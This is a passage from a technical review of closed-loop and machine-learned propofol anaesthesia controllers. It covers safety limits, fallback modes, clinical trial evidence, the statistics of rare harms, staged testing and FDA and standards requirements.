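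No fixed ceiling suits both the patient with a false reading and the patient with an unusual need. One compromise is to set the ceiling after induction, for example at 30% above the concentration that has kept the patient steady. This gives 3.9 mg/L for the first patient and 6.5 mg/L for the second. However, this method offers no protection during induction, and an artefact during the steady period would distort the ceiling. The anaesthetist must also be able to change a limit, since no algorithm can reliably distinguish the two patients using the BIS alone.

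### Preventing accumulated error

While a dose limit is restricting the pump, the controller's accumulated error can keep growing, as it can when the pump reaches its own maximum rate. In the example with a ceiling of 4 mg/L, the reading returns to its true value of 36 after five minutes, but the controller still computes a rate of 18 mg/min. The pump would stay at its limit for almost three more minutes.

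Anti-windup corrects this. In the version van Heusden and colleagues tested, called back-calculation, the controller adds one more term to the input of its accumulated sum:

(rate delivered − rate requested) / Tt

Tt is 60 seconds. At two minutes in the example, the delivered rate is about 9 mg/min below the requested one, so the new term lowers the sum by about 9 mg/min per minute, which more than offsets the error still accumulating. When the reading returns to normal, the controller immediately cuts the rate to less than 2 mg/min. Without a dose or concentration limit, the pump would have delivered everything the controller requested, and this correction would have done nothing.

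Van Heusden and colleagues compared back-calculation with two more elaborate methods in simulation. One had a mathematical guarantee of stability, but it responded too weakly when surgery roused a patient with slow clearance. The guarantee depended on an accurate patient model, but concentration limits mostly act in patients whom the average model describes badly. Back-calculation generally has no such guarantee, but it worked well in all three test scenarios.

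### The Vancouver system in patients

*Design and Evaluation of a Closed-Loop Anesthesia System With Robust Control* (West, van Heusden and colleagues, 2018) tested the UBC system in 127 adults with a median age of 64. The system's depth index came from a NeuroSENSE monitor, which also uses the EEG. "Robust" means that engineers tuned the controller to tolerate differences between patients instead of fitting it to one average patient. A separate safety layer kept the estimated effect-site concentrations of propofol and remifentanil within limits, regardless of the controller's output.

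In the first phase, with 52 patients, the system controlled only propofol, and remifentanil was given by target-controlled infusion. In the second phase, with 75 patients, the system also adjusted remifentanil to counter sudden rises in the index. The index stayed within 10 points of its target for a median of 84% of the maintenance period in the first phase and 88% in the second.

The lower propofol limit took effect in 58% of operations in the first phase and 68% in the second. In 2014, van Heusden and colleagues had expected patients to reach the limits only if they were far from average, but the lower limit has become a routine part of dosing. Whenever it takes effect, it raises the propofol dose above the controller's output, based on an estimated concentration.

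This may be worth accepting for protection against awareness, especially when a muscle relaxant could be lowering the reading. But the lower limit can also overdose a patient who clears the drug slowly. One of the 2014 patients stayed below an index of 40 even at the lower limit, which had to be reduced from 1.5 to 1 mg/L. In such a patient, the real concentration is higher than predicted, so the lower limit keeps adding drug that the patient does not need.

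### What the proofs guarantee

Simulation can test the safety layer only in a finite number of cases. *A Formally-Verified Safety System for Closed-Loop Anesthesia* (Yousefi, van Heusden and colleagues, 2017) proves that the safety layer keeps drug concentrations within the therapeutic range for every allowed infusion and every allowed state of the model. The proof applies to concentrations predicted by a population-average drug model, because nobody can measure real concentrations continuously during surgery. If a patient's real concentration is 43% above the prediction, as in the patient with slow clearance described earlier, it would reach 11.4 mg/L when the predicted concentration is at the ceiling of 8 mg/L, still within the proved limit.

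Yousefi, van Heusden and colleagues (2019) extended the proof to blood pressure in *A formalized safety system for closed-loop anesthesia with pharmacokinetic and pharmacodynamic constraints*. In their simulations, the extra limit lengthened induction, particularly in patients whose blood pressure is sensitive to propofol. The researchers suggest such patients may need a drug that raises blood pressure.

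The group's 2018 study, which used a set of models from at-risk patients, rests on a theorem for models of the form:

dx/dt = Ai·x + αi·B·u, with αi > 0

Here x is the patient's state and u the infusion rate. Ai and αi may differ between patients, but B, the direction in which the drug pushes the state, is the same for all. The rate that moves one modelled patient away from danger fastest therefore does the same for all the others, so the controller needs only one safe action. This works only if the real patient matches one of the models.

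In the version that Hosseinzadeh and colleagues tested, the safety layer takes over gradually by blending two doses:

dose = (1 − β)·(controller's dose) + β·(safe dose)

β is 0 while the patient is well inside the safe region and rises to 1 at its edge. If full control by the safety layer starts at a distance of zero and blending starts at 0.2, a patient at 0.05 has a β of 0.75. Putting such a layer around a learned policy is more practical than verifying the whole policy, but the policy would need training or testing with the layer switched on, since the layer changes how the patient responds to its requests.

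### Predictive control with built-in limits

Model predictive control plans ahead, so it can slow the infusion before reaching a limit. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues compared it with two add-on safety layers in 44 simulated patients, using the same limits on rate, concentration and blood pressure. The add-ons were the blending method above and a reference governor, which moves the target towards its final value only as fast as the limits allow.

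| Method | Mean induction time | Longest induction time |
|---|---|---|
| Model predictive control | 4.3 min | 7.2 min |
| Blended safety layer | 5.3 min | 11.6 min |
| Reference governor | 7.1 min | 30.9 min |

All three kept every patient within the limits, but the researchers call the longest induction with the governor clinically unacceptable. Predictive control did best here. It started from a slightly different basic controller, though, which may explain part of its lead.

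A further test, on a patient with slow clearance, exposed a more dangerous fault in the governor. The governor had lowered the target index to keep the drug above its minimum concentration. When surgery then roused the patient, the controller measured the error from this lowered target and gave an overdose. Predictive control had the opposite weakness, responding less strongly to the surgery than the blended layer did, probably because its model did not match the patient.

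In December 2025, Raymond and colleagues proved that if a controller knows every drug concentration exactly and starts with an allowed plan, it can always find another, and the modelled patient settles at the target. Their simulation covered ten minutes in one patient, a 56-year-old woman. The limits also offer little protection, because they apply only to infusion rates and allow up to 6.67 mg/s (400 mg/min) of propofol, four times the ceiling in Hosseinzadeh's comparison.

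The controller in the group's 2026 paper works from estimated concentrations, but Raymond and colleagues state that its guarantees still require exact concentrations, a correct model and a constant target. They tested other conditions only in simulation. Moving the target gradually during induction barely changed the average lowest BIS (37.1 instead of 36.9) but lengthened the settling time from 3.1 to 4.1 minutes. Noise in the readings made the infusion rates jump about in a way the researchers call inconsistent with clinical practice.

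Neither proof protects against a false reading, because both assume that the BIS accurately measures the patient's state. If an artefact added a constant 20 points, a controller that worked exactly as proved would hold the displayed BIS at 50 while the patient's true value was 30.

### Fallback and the time to take over

When a device detects a fault that it cannot correct, it stops automatic control and enters a fallback mode. Which mode it enters depends on what has failed. Stopping the pump is safest after an overdose, but the patient will eventually wake if it stays off. In the example patient, at a steady 3 mg/L, the BIS would rise above 60 a little over two minutes after the pump stopped. The effect-site concentration would fall to 1.6 mg/L, a level that van Heusden and colleagues associate with waking, in just under seven minutes. Surgical stimulation could shorten both times.

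Holding the latest rate avoids this but can prolong the effect of the fault. If the device detected the muscle artefact after five minutes and held the rate at 32 mg/min, the concentration would approach 8 mg/L within another five minutes. A better fallback is to return to target-controlled infusion at the last concentration reached while the signal was reliable. This still relies on the drug model, and it cannot help if the syringe is empty or the line has come loose.

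The anaesthetist then has to work out what happened. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) lists automation bias (believing automated information without checking it), complacency, loss of awareness of the patient's state and loss of skill among the risks of closed-loop devices. A false high reading encourages automation bias because the display shows a BIS of 70 and a rising infusion rate, as it would if the controller were responding correctly to a patient who was waking up.

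Experiments in other fields suggest that the risk is large. In 1999, Skitka and colleagues had student volunteers monitor a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that occasionally failed to report an event. Volunteers without the aid responded to 97% of these events, and those with it to 59%. A 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, mostly of medical decision support, found that wrong computer advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Anaesthetists are trained to cross-check their monitors, so they may do better than students, but they also have more time to lose attention during a long, uneventful operation.

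Driving experiments give some idea of how long a handover takes. Eriksson and Stanton reported in 2017 that drivers in a simulator took between 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. An anaesthetist has a harder task. Taking over the pump is quick, but finding the cause of the problem may mean checking the electrodes, the line, the blood pressure and what the surgeon is doing. In the worked example, the true BIS falls below 40 a little over two minutes after the artefact begins. If the fault triggers no alarm, the anaesthetist has to notice it, find the cause and act within that time. Researchers could measure anaesthetists' response times directly in a simulator by introducing a false reading without warning, with and without automatic control.

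The screen can make handover easier by showing why automation stopped, the last trustworthy reading, the predicted concentration and how far the recent dose exceeds the patient's usual one. The system should use alarms more sparingly. Van Heusden and colleagues intended a concentration limit to alert the anaesthetist to an unusual patient, but the lower limit later took effect in about two-thirds of the operations in West's study. If an alarm had sounded each time, anaesthetists would soon have learned to ignore it.

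## What trials in people show and what they can rule out

Researchers have compared closed-loop anaesthesia with manual dosing in well over a thousand patients. Most of these trials measured how closely the BIS followed its target, and few looked at patients' health afterwards. Learned controllers have been tested in people much less often, and the main test in anaesthesia involved fifteen healthy students.

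### The 2026 meta-analysis

In April 2026, Felippe and colleagues published a meta-analysis in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia* that pooled 17 trials with 1,898 patients. The trials compared BIS-guided closed loops with manual dosing by clinicians. *Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"* (Eichhorn, 2026) gives the main results, and Medical Dialogues' *Would You Trust a Computer to Deliver Your Anesthesia?* adds some of the figures.

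| Outcome | Closed loop compared with manual dosing |
|---|---|
| Time with BIS within 10 points of target | 17.6% more, or about 20 minutes in a two-hour operation |
| Time with BIS below 40 | 17.2% less |
| Time with BIS above 60 | no difference |
| Time until removal of the breathing tube | 1.7 minutes shorter |
| Propofol use | no difference |
| Use of drugs that raise blood pressure | no difference |

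The 17.6% is a share of the whole operation, since it corresponds to twenty minutes in two hours. If the 17.2% is too, nearly all the extra time near the target came from time that patients would otherwise have spent too deeply anaesthetised. Anaesthetists tend to anaesthetise too deeply because they fear awareness, and the controllers mostly corrected that.

Lighter anaesthesia didn't save any propofol, but the expected saving is tiny. For the example patient in the previous section, who needs 3 mg/L for a BIS of 50, a BIS of 42 takes about 8% less propofol than a BIS of 38. If that difference lasted for a sixth of the operation, it would reduce the total by little more than 1%.

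The controllers seem to have been conventional. Eichhorn mentions only "computerized controller algorithms". Medical Dialogues describes a progression from PID control to fuzzy logic, which uses graded rules instead of yes-or-no ones, and then to machine learning "in some prototypes". It doesn't link any of the 17 trials to a learned controller. Other reports of closed-loop trials are consistent with this. The system that Liu and colleagues tested adds a BIS loop to TCI, and *Artificial Intelligence in Perioperative Planning and Management of Liver Resection* describes a 70-patient trial of closed-loop TCI with similar benefits. The pooled results are therefore evidence for feedback control but provide little evidence about machine-learned controllers.

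Automating one drug also doesn't guarantee good control of the other. *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration* reports a trial in burn surgery in which an expert system set the remifentanil dose using a monitor of the body's response to pain. The BIS was on target 37% of the time with the system and 43% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. In both groups, the BIS was below 40 more than half the time.

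### Why time near the target is only a surrogate

A surrogate outcome is a measurement that stands in for what patients care about, such as waking without confusion. Time near the BIS target is a convenient surrogate because every operation produces hundreds of readings. But it favours closed loops, which are designed to hold BIS steady, while an anaesthetist may let it drift for a good reason, such as falling blood pressure. False readings are also included, so a controller misled by muscle activity can still get a perfect score.

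The meta-analysis also found lower wobble, lower inaccuracy and a better "global score" with automation. The global score, which was the main outcome in Liu's trial, adds inaccuracy to wobble and divides the sum by the share of time in range. All these measures come from the same BIS readings, so they add little independent evidence.

Besch, Vettoretti and colleagues (2018), in *Early post-operative cognitive dysfunction after closed-loop versus manual target controlled-infusion*, give the usual argument for why better control might improve health. Anaesthetic drugs may harm the brain, so a controller that avoids excessively deep anaesthesia and unnecessary drug use could protect patients' thinking after surgery. The meta-analysis supports the claim that controllers avoid excessive depth, but not the claim that they avoid unnecessary drug use.

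Trials in which anaesthetists simply watched the BIS give some evidence of the effects of avoiding deep anaesthesia. *Recent Advances in Preventing and Managing Postoperative Delirium* describes the CODA trial, which randomised 921 patients aged 60 or over to BIS-guided or routine anaesthesia. Delirium (acute confusion) was 8.6 percentage points less common with BIS guidance (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 13.7). However, delirium was a secondary outcome, and staff checked for it only once a day.

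In *Neuromonitoring depth of anesthesia and its association with postoperative delirium*, researchers either showed the BIS to the anaesthetist or hid it. Patients spent an average of 11.6 minutes with a BIS below 40 when it was visible and 26.6 minutes when it was hidden. This 15-minute difference is not far from the reduction in the closed-loop trials. Delirium developed in 27 patients in the visible group and 42 in the hidden group.

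Pooled results are less consistent. *Effect of Anaesthesia Depth on Postoperative Delirium and Postoperative Cognitive Dysfunction* (Ling, Yang and Lee, 2022) combined 15 studies with 5,392 patients. Lighter anaesthesia was linked to less delirium and to less cognitive dysfunction at three months, but it made no significant difference to cognitive dysfunction at seven days. *Effectiveness Assessment of Bispectral Index Monitoring Compared with Conventional Monitoring* found an 18% lower risk of delirium with BIS monitoring, but the confidence interval ran from 37% lower to 8% higher. Monitoring had no clear effect on abnormal blood pressure. The first analysis compared depths of anaesthesia, while the second compared monitoring methods, and a monitor helps only if the anaesthetist acts on it. Lighter anaesthesia probably prevents some delirium, but a hospital may be able to get much of that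 benefit without a controller.

One trial measured cognition after automated anaesthesia directly. Joosten assessed 87 patients, about half of whom were managed by three automatic controllers together. A week after surgery, the median score on a cognitive test was down one point in the manual group and unchanged in the automated group (P = 0.033). The confidence interval for the difference ran from 0 to 3 points. According to Research Square, the other cognitive tests showed no difference between the groups, and the trial could not separate the effects of the three controllers. The automated group also had better control of carbon dioxide and a lower fluid balance, so the anaesthetic controller may not have caused the difference in scores.

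*Hemodynamic stability of closed-loop anesthesia systems* pooled 20 studies with 1,402 people. Mean arterial pressure was in range 88.2% of the time with closed loops and 85.1% with manual control, a difference of about four minutes in a two-hour operation. The studies varied widely in what they measured. Equal use of blood-pressure drugs in the 2026 meta-analysis doesn't establish that circulation was stable, because anaesthetists may treat low pressure with fluid or leave it untreated. Medical Dialogues nevertheless treats the equal use as a sign of stability.

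### Fifteen volunteers and a learned policy

Moore and colleagues trained a policy on simulated patients, then tested it in an operating room at Stanford on 11 men and 4 women aged 18 to 26. Nobody had surgery, and propofol was the only anaesthetic drug. Every five seconds, the policy used the BIS reading to select one of 15 infusion rates between 0 and 60 mg/min.

Each volunteer started with a BIS target of either 40 or 60, chosen at random. The policy held that target undisturbed for 15 minutes. The researchers then applied a burst of electrical pulses to the thigh to imitate a surgical stimulus, and the policy continued for another 15 minutes. Each volunteer then repeated the sequence at the other target. In total, the volunteers spent about 15 hours under maintenance control.

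The policy clearly worked, but its accuracy depends on which of the paper's figures one uses. The summary figures are better than those calculated here from the results printed for each volunteer:

| | Target 40 | Target 60 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean inaccuracy, paper's summary | 7.4% | 2.8% | 5.1% |
| Mean inaccuracy, from individual results | 9.5% | 3.4% | 6.5% |
| Median time within 5 points of target, paper's summary | 79.0% | 92.8% | 85.5% |
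| Median time within 5 points of target, from individual results | 67.2% | 89.1% | 76.1% |

Moore and colleagues had set goals of at most 7.5% for inaccuracy and at least 80% for time within five points of the target BIS. The policy met both goals overall according to the summary figures, but missed the 80% goal according to the individual figures. Different smoothing of the BIS signal might explain the discrepancy. The worst result came from a volunteer with a cold, who coughed and spent 28% of the time within five points of the lower target.

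The researchers kept the policy fixed during the sessions, partly because an ethics board would find a fixed policy easier to approve. An anaesthesiologist started the automatic control, and the team monitored vital signs and stepped in when necessary. But the controller could not reliably handle a long loss of the BIS signal, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it unsuitable for general use. An earlier version had caused the BIS to oscillate in pilot volunteers, so the researchers changed how the policy processed its readings.

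The volunteers were not having surgery, which caused an unexpected problem when the BIS target rose from 40 to 60. The policy correctly stopped the infusion to let anaesthesia lighten, but five of the eight volunteers who underwent this change apparently fell into natural sleep, which also lowers the BIS. In one case, the reading stayed near 40 for ten minutes with the pump off, until a clinician spoke to the volunteer and shook their shoulder. Surgery would normally prevent such sleep, but it would also involve opioids, bleeding and stronger stimulation, none of which the policy had to handle in this trial. Induction took about 12.5 minutes, which Moore and colleagues admit is longer than most surgeons would like.

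Moore and colleagues tested the policy without a control group, although the liver-surgery review says it was more accurate and stable than conventional control. They only compared their results with published figures for other controllers, which had often been used in surgical patients, whose anaesthesia is harder to control than that of healthy students.

No later test of a learned anaesthetic controller in people appears to have been published, including in 2025 and 2026, although a trial may be under way. Zarei and Torgerson's list of 26 studies gives weak support to their claim that a small number of learned systems have reached prospective evaluation. At least six entries are reviews, which their criteria exclude. They list Absalom and Schnider's review of TCI as a simulation study. One entry labelled clinical, by Ren and colleagues, describes a network that predicts BIS.

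### Neural networks that deliver insulin

Diabetes researchers have gone further. The University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) describes a crossover trial in which fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes stayed in a hotel and each spent 20 hours on an advanced conventional controller and 20 hours on a neural network. Their glucose was in the target range 87% of the time with the conventional controller and 86% with the network. The network needed only a sixth of the computation, so it could run on a small insulin pump.

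*Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) tested a smaller network in the daily lives of six adults. Each spent a week on their usual care and a week on the network, in random order.

| | Usual care | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Mean glucose | 168 mg/dL | 161 mg/dL |
| Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 63.3% | 66.4% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 0.9% | 1.6% |

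No serious adverse events occurred. Six people are too few to conclude much from the small gain in time in range or the small rise in low glucose.

The smaller network was built to copy an existing controller, so the trial tested how closely it did so. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that 99% of its small doses differed from the original algorithm's by less than 0.032 units of insulin, and that the two never differed when glucose was below 70. The other 1% also matters, because it would include about three commands a day if the pump received one every five minutes.

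Anaesthesia researchers could likewise train a network to copy a controller that has already worked in patients, then measure how often the two disagree before connecting the network to a pump. The copy would need less computation than the original but would not produce better doses. A policy that finds its own doses, like Moore's, could bring more benefit but needs much more testing.

### What a trial without serious events rules out

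If the true rate of a harm is p, the chance that n patients all escape it is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no events:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The next table applies the formula to the trials above to show what they could have excluded if no patient under automatic control had come to harm. It assumes that the trials in the meta-analysis split their patients equally between the two groups.

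| Patients under automatic control | Highest rate not excluded |
|---|---|
| 15, Moore's volunteers | 18% by the exact formula (3/n gives 20%) |
| 56, average closed-loop group in the 2026 meta-analysis | 5% |
| 706, closed-loop groups in the blood-pressure review | 0.42%, or 1 in 235 |
| 949, all closed-loop groups in the 2026 meta-analysis | 0.32%, or 1 in 316 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |

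Moore and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.13% of surgical patients experience awareness. At that rate, the chance of seeing no cases among 949 patients is 29%. Even if a controller doubled the rate, the chance would still be about 8%. Trials of this size therefore can't establish the claim in Medical Dialogues that closed loops carried no increased risk of awareness. The equal time above a BIS of 60 is reassuring, but it is another surrogate measure.

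Pooling also makes the evidence for any one controller look stronger than it is. The 949 patients were treated by different systems, and a fault in one may be absent from the others. An average-sized trial of a single controller could miss a harm that affects one patient in twenty. A retrained policy is in effect a new controller, so patients treated with the old one count as evidence of its safety only if its developers can show that the two behave alike.

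Even 3,000 patients may include few of those at greatest risk. If 5% of them were over 80, that would be 150 patients, and seeing no events among them would exclude only rates above 2% in that group. A single event among n patients raises the upper limit on the event rate to about 4.7/n, so a team would then need roughly 4,700 patients to exclude a rate above 1 in 1,000.

### Moving towards automatic control in stages

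A learned controller could reach patients in four stages, each with a stopping rule that the team fixes in advance. The rules below are examples.

| Stage | Who sets the dose | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | anaesthetist, who cannot see the controller's output | the controller recommends more propofol when BIS and blood pressure are both low |
| Advice | anaesthetist, who sees the recommendation | an anaesthetist follows advice that reviewers judge dangerous |
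| Supervised control | controller, within dose limits | three serious takeovers in the first 30 patients |
| Randomised trial | controller or comparison treatment, by chance | an independent committee finds clear evidence of harm |

In silent running, the controller receives live data and the team records the doses it would have given. This exposes crashes, lost signals and gross errors without risk to patients, so a team can collect data from 3,000 operations. As with replaying old records, the method is limited because the controller's doses never affect the readings.

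Absalom and Schnider expect artificial intelligence to produce useful advisory systems, and possibly closed-loop ones. A stage in which the system only recommends doses tests how anaesthetists work with it. Researchers could show the recommendations in a random half of operations and compare the doses patients receive with and without them. They should also record how often anaesthetists reject bad advice. If they accept nearly all advice, their supervision will offer little protection once the system controls the doses itself.

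Supervised control is the first real test of the loop. It makes sense to begin with healthy adults having minor surgery and to let the anaesthetist induce anaesthesia by hand. The team can then add older and sicker patients in small groups. A serious takeover is one in which the anaesthetist has to switch the controller off to prevent harm. The rule in the table would stop the study by chance about 2% of the time if the true rate of serious takeovers were 2%, and would stop it 85% of the time if the rate were 15%. A single case of awareness or cardiac arrest should pause the study until independent reviewers find the cause.

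The randomised trial should include a well-tuned conventional closed loop as well as manual dosing. Conventional loops already keep the BIS nearer its target than anaesthetists do, so beating manual dosing would not show that learning adds anything. Anaesthetists will know how the pump is controlled, but the staff who assess patients afterwards need not know. These staff should check for delirium several times a day, which CODA did not do.

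If a controller reduced delirium as much as BIS guidance did in CODA, from about 25% of patients to 16%, a trial would need about 340 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. To detect half that effect, it would need about 1,500 per group. Detecting a doubling of awareness from 0.13% would take around 18,000 patients per group, and no anaesthetic controller is likely to be tested in a trial that large before it enters use. Hospitals that adopted one would therefore have to keep counting cases of awareness themselves.

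## What regulators and technical standards require

The most relevant official document for a learned propofol controller is the FDA's 2023 guidance on devices that adjust treatment automatically from a measurement of the patient. It covers closed-loop control in detail but machine learning only briefly. Its examples include machines that set inhaled anaesthetic from the gas in each breath and pumps that set an infusion rate from the EEG. A target-controlled infusion (TCI) pump on its own is not such a device under the guidance, because it does not measure the patient.

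Most of the guidance is advice, and a manufacturer can take another approach if it satisfies the law. The law requires manufacturers to show that a design meets its specifications (verification) and users' needs (validation). Since February 2026, they have had to do so under a rule based on ISO 13485, the international quality management standard for medical devices. A device's route to market depends on its risk class. Devices in the highest class need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

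### Hazards from the patient, the device and the user

The FDA asks manufacturers to list what could go wrong, the harm that could follow and how the design deals with it. It sorts the causes into three groups.

| Source of hazard | Examples from the guidance | Example with propofol |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | differences between patients, changes within one patient, other treatments, side effects | an extra dose of remifentanil halfway through the operation |
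| Device | false sensor readings, delays, a pump at its limit, lost communication, cyberattack | tense forehead muscles raise the BIS |
| User | over-trust, loss of attention, loss of skill | an anaesthetist assumes that a rising infusion rate is correct |

When assessing patient hazards, manufacturers should state where the device uses less information than current practice. An anaesthetist weighs BIS against blood pressure, heart rate and the stage of surgery, so the maker of a controller that receives only BIS has to explain why that is enough. The agency also lists the fall in blood pressure caused by anaesthetics as a side effect to consider. Several of the learned policies described earlier had no blood-pressure term in their reward, so their developers would have to show that something else in the system protects against low blood pressure.

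The patients considered should include the worst cases, based for example on published measurements. The 2020 propofol policy by Schamberg and colleagues would fall short because it was trained on a narrower range of ke0 than was measured in just 18 healthy volunteers.

The FDA warns that a sensor accurate enough to inform a clinician may not be accurate enough to control a pump. It recommends that a company building its loop around another firm's brain monitor check the monitor's recalls and incident reports, have a way to detect changes to the monitor, and name the compatible software versions in its labelling. These recommendations would apply directly to a new version of a brain index.

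Two control loops on one patient need particular care because one can hide the other's error. Suppose one loop sets propofol from BIS while another sets norepinephrine from blood pressure. If a muscle artefact raises the BIS, the first loop gives more propofol, the patient's blood pressure starts to fall, and the second loop brings it back up. The anaesthetist then sees a normal blood pressure and a BIS that the controller seems to be treating, and misses the fall in pressure that would have exposed the false reading. The FDA raises a similar concern about single loops, since a device that keeps a measurement steady can prevent the alarm that would have shown the patient was deteriorating. It therefore recommends that the screen show past and present doses, because an unexplained change in dose may be the only remaining sign of a problem.

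### Worst-case tests, limits and records

The FDA recommends stress tests on the finished device that cover differences between patients, changes within a patient, and faults such as a noisy sensor or a failed pump. Manufacturers can also show that the device meets its specifications at every combination of its adjustable settings. A propofol controller with five BIS targets, four rate ceilings and a yes-or-no opioid setting has 40 combinations. Testing each one on 1,000 simulated patients under each of ten kinds of disturbance takes 400,000 runs, more than any trial in people could cover. At one second per run, a single computer would finish in under five days. The FDA's guidance gives no minimum number of runs and no acceptable failure rate. The earlier section on unfamiliar patients describes how to choose these stress tests.

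The agency's suggested dose constraints include upper and lower limits, limits on how fast the dose changes, and limits on the total given, including drug "the body has not yet responded to". For propofol, the effect-site equation estimates that last quantity. Constraints should also fit the drug's labelling, which is not simple for propofol. The ceiling of 100 mg/min in some of the controllers described earlier is about 1,430 µg/kg/min for a 70 kg patient, seven times the highest maintenance rate in Pfizer's schedule. But induction needs rates well above maintenance, so a manufacturer would have to compare the controller with the label phase by phase.

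Fallback modes should let the clinician take over safely. In one example from the guidance, a system that loses its sensor alerts the user and continues treatment at a predetermined level. The screen should then show why the mode changed, how much drug the patient has received and how to fix the problem. If the clinician gives the drug manually before restarting automatic control, the device should prompt them to enter the amount, because it would otherwise apply its limits to the wrong total.

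For many faults in a closed-loop propofol system, the best fallback is probably to return to target-controlled infusion (TCI) at the last reliable concentration. The FDA has not approved TCI, so an American manufacturer might have to justify the fallback mode as well as the closed-loop controller. A fixed infusion rate would avoid having to justify TCI, but the propofol concentration would then drift as the tissues took up the drug.

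The FDA suggests logging the system's variables, mode switches, clinicians' interventions, inputs to the screen and anything else needed to find the cause of a failure. For a learned controller, the log should include the exact version of the network, the inputs it received and the dose it calculated before any limit reduced it. Without all three, investigators could not rerun the decision or tell whether the fault lay in the network or the safety layer. A three-hour operation with a decision every five seconds produces only 2,160 entries, so storage is not an obstacle.

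### Testing the anaesthetist's response

Manufacturers often deal with a remaining hazard by telling the user to watch for it. If the instructions rely on a clinician to recognise danger and step in, the FDA accepts this only if the manufacturer provides test results showing that it works. Designers should also allow for the time a clinician needs to react.

A manufacturer could supply such results from the simulator test suggested earlier, in which users face a false BIS reading without warning. In its general advice on human-factors testing, the FDA suggests including at least 15 people from each group of users. If all 15 responded in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%, by the same calculation as for Moore's 15 volunteers. Such a test can therefore reveal a confusing screen, but it cannot show that users take over reliably.

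The FDA also doubts that simulation will reveal every error of this kind, because over-trust develops with use. An anaesthetist in a half-hour test expects something to go wrong, but may pay less attention after 200 uneventful operations. The agency therefore recommends that clinical studies record how users behave when real faults occur, and thinks some human-factors tests may need to take place during actual use. It also suggests training in which clinicians experience automation failures and their own complacency. Although skills fade, it doesn't specify how often to repeat that training.

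### When a simulated patient counts as evidence

The FDA allows simulations to supplement animal and clinical studies or, in some circumstances, replace them. Manufacturers can simulate the whole system or use hardware-in-the-loop testing, which connects the real device to a simulated patient. Sensors measure what the pump delivers, a computer calculates the simulated patient's response, and a signal generator feeds that response to the monitor. This can reveal a slow pump start or a lost message that a fully simulated test would miss.

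Brain monitors make this difficult because they accept only an EEG, while the simulated patient has a BIS of, say, 45. The tester has to create an EEG that the monitor's secret formula will turn into 45. Researchers have already used artificial signals of this kind to measure the delays of three monitors. The signal generator and the connection to the pump add their own delays, which the FDA asks testers to measure and allow for.

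For assessing patient models, the agency refers manufacturers to V&V 40 (verification and validation), an American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) standard on the credibility of computer models for medical devices. Manufacturers first define the model's context of use, meaning the exact question the simulation will help to answer. They need more evidence when the model has more influence on the decision and when a wrong decision could do more harm. A simulator used to choose settings for a closely supervised pilot study needs less evidence than one that replaces part of a clinical trial.

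Verification means checking that the computer solves the equations correctly, for example by halving the time step and seeing whether the predicted concentrations change. Validation tests whether the equations describe patients, and for this the FDA wants predictions compared with experimental or clinical data that nobody used to develop the model. The agency also asks how omitted processes might affect the result, how sensitive the result is to uncertain parameters, and whether the validation data suit the context of use.

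Hawthorne's comparison with blood samples gives only limited support for the pump's predictions. The samples came from people other than Schnider's volunteers, but all were from short infusions before surgery.

| Proposed use of a simulator based on Schnider's model | Support from Hawthorne's data |
|---|---|
| concentrations in the first 45 minutes in similar adults | direct, including the size of the errors |
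| concentrations after three hours | weak, because clearance errors take longer to build up |
| changes during bleeding or surgery | none, because sampling took place before surgery |
| BIS or blood pressure | none, because the comparison concerned only concentrations |

The lower rows of this table matter most for a closed-loop test of a propofol controller. A developer would therefore have to combine several validation studies and check that the model's parts work together. The FDA accepts validation of individual parts as supporting evidence, but asks manufacturers to consider how uncertainty in each part affects the result.

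Manufacturers should generally also use one model for design and a different, more detailed one for evaluation. Neither Schamberg's 2020 policy nor the AReS policy was tested this way, so a reviewer who followed the guidance would ask for a second simulator.

A good match with held-out records would not be enough to validate a simulator learned from records, such as the random forest that Li and colleagues used, because those records include few unusual doses. Validation would need data from patients who received planned doses across the range the controller could give. V&V 40 offers a way to state this requirement, but the developer and the agency still have to agree how much evidence meets it.

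The FDA asks manufacturers that use animal studies to explain how the animal differs from people in its response to the drug and in how much that response varies. Tests in healthy young pigs may show that a pump and its alarms work together, but they provide little evidence of how propofol affects frail 80-year-olds.

### What IEC 60601-1-10 and ISO 14971 add

The 2023 guidance refers throughout to IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for developing controllers that act on a patient's body. Under the current edition, consolidated in July 2020, manufacturers describe a control loop in common terms by specifying its response time, settling time, overshoot, steady deviation from the target and tracking error. They then analyse which disturbances could degrade this performance. Other clauses cover fallback modes, alarms, logging, usability and instructions.

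A manufacturer that specified overshoot would have to report a drop to a BIS of 25 during induction, which can go unnoticed if only the median error is reported. The clinical limit is still a matter of judgement, because no general standard for closed loops can set how far BIS may fall in an elderly patient having heart surgery.

ISO 14971 covers risk management for all medical devices and defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. The manufacturer decides in advance which risks are acceptable, estimates each one, reduces it if necessary and checks whether the fix has created a new hazard. A safer design is preferred to an alarm, and an alarm to a warning in the manual. The Vancouver system's lower limit on propofol can overdose a patient who clears the drug slowly, so it would need its own risk analysis.

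The standard doesn't set acceptable levels of risk. It continues to apply after the device goes on sale, when reports from hospitals may show that a risk estimate was wrong. The first estimate is unusually hard to make for a learned controller. Engineers can use data on past motors to estimate how often a pump motor fails, but nobody has comparable data on how often a propofol policy performs badly for a patient.

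### The gap for machine learning

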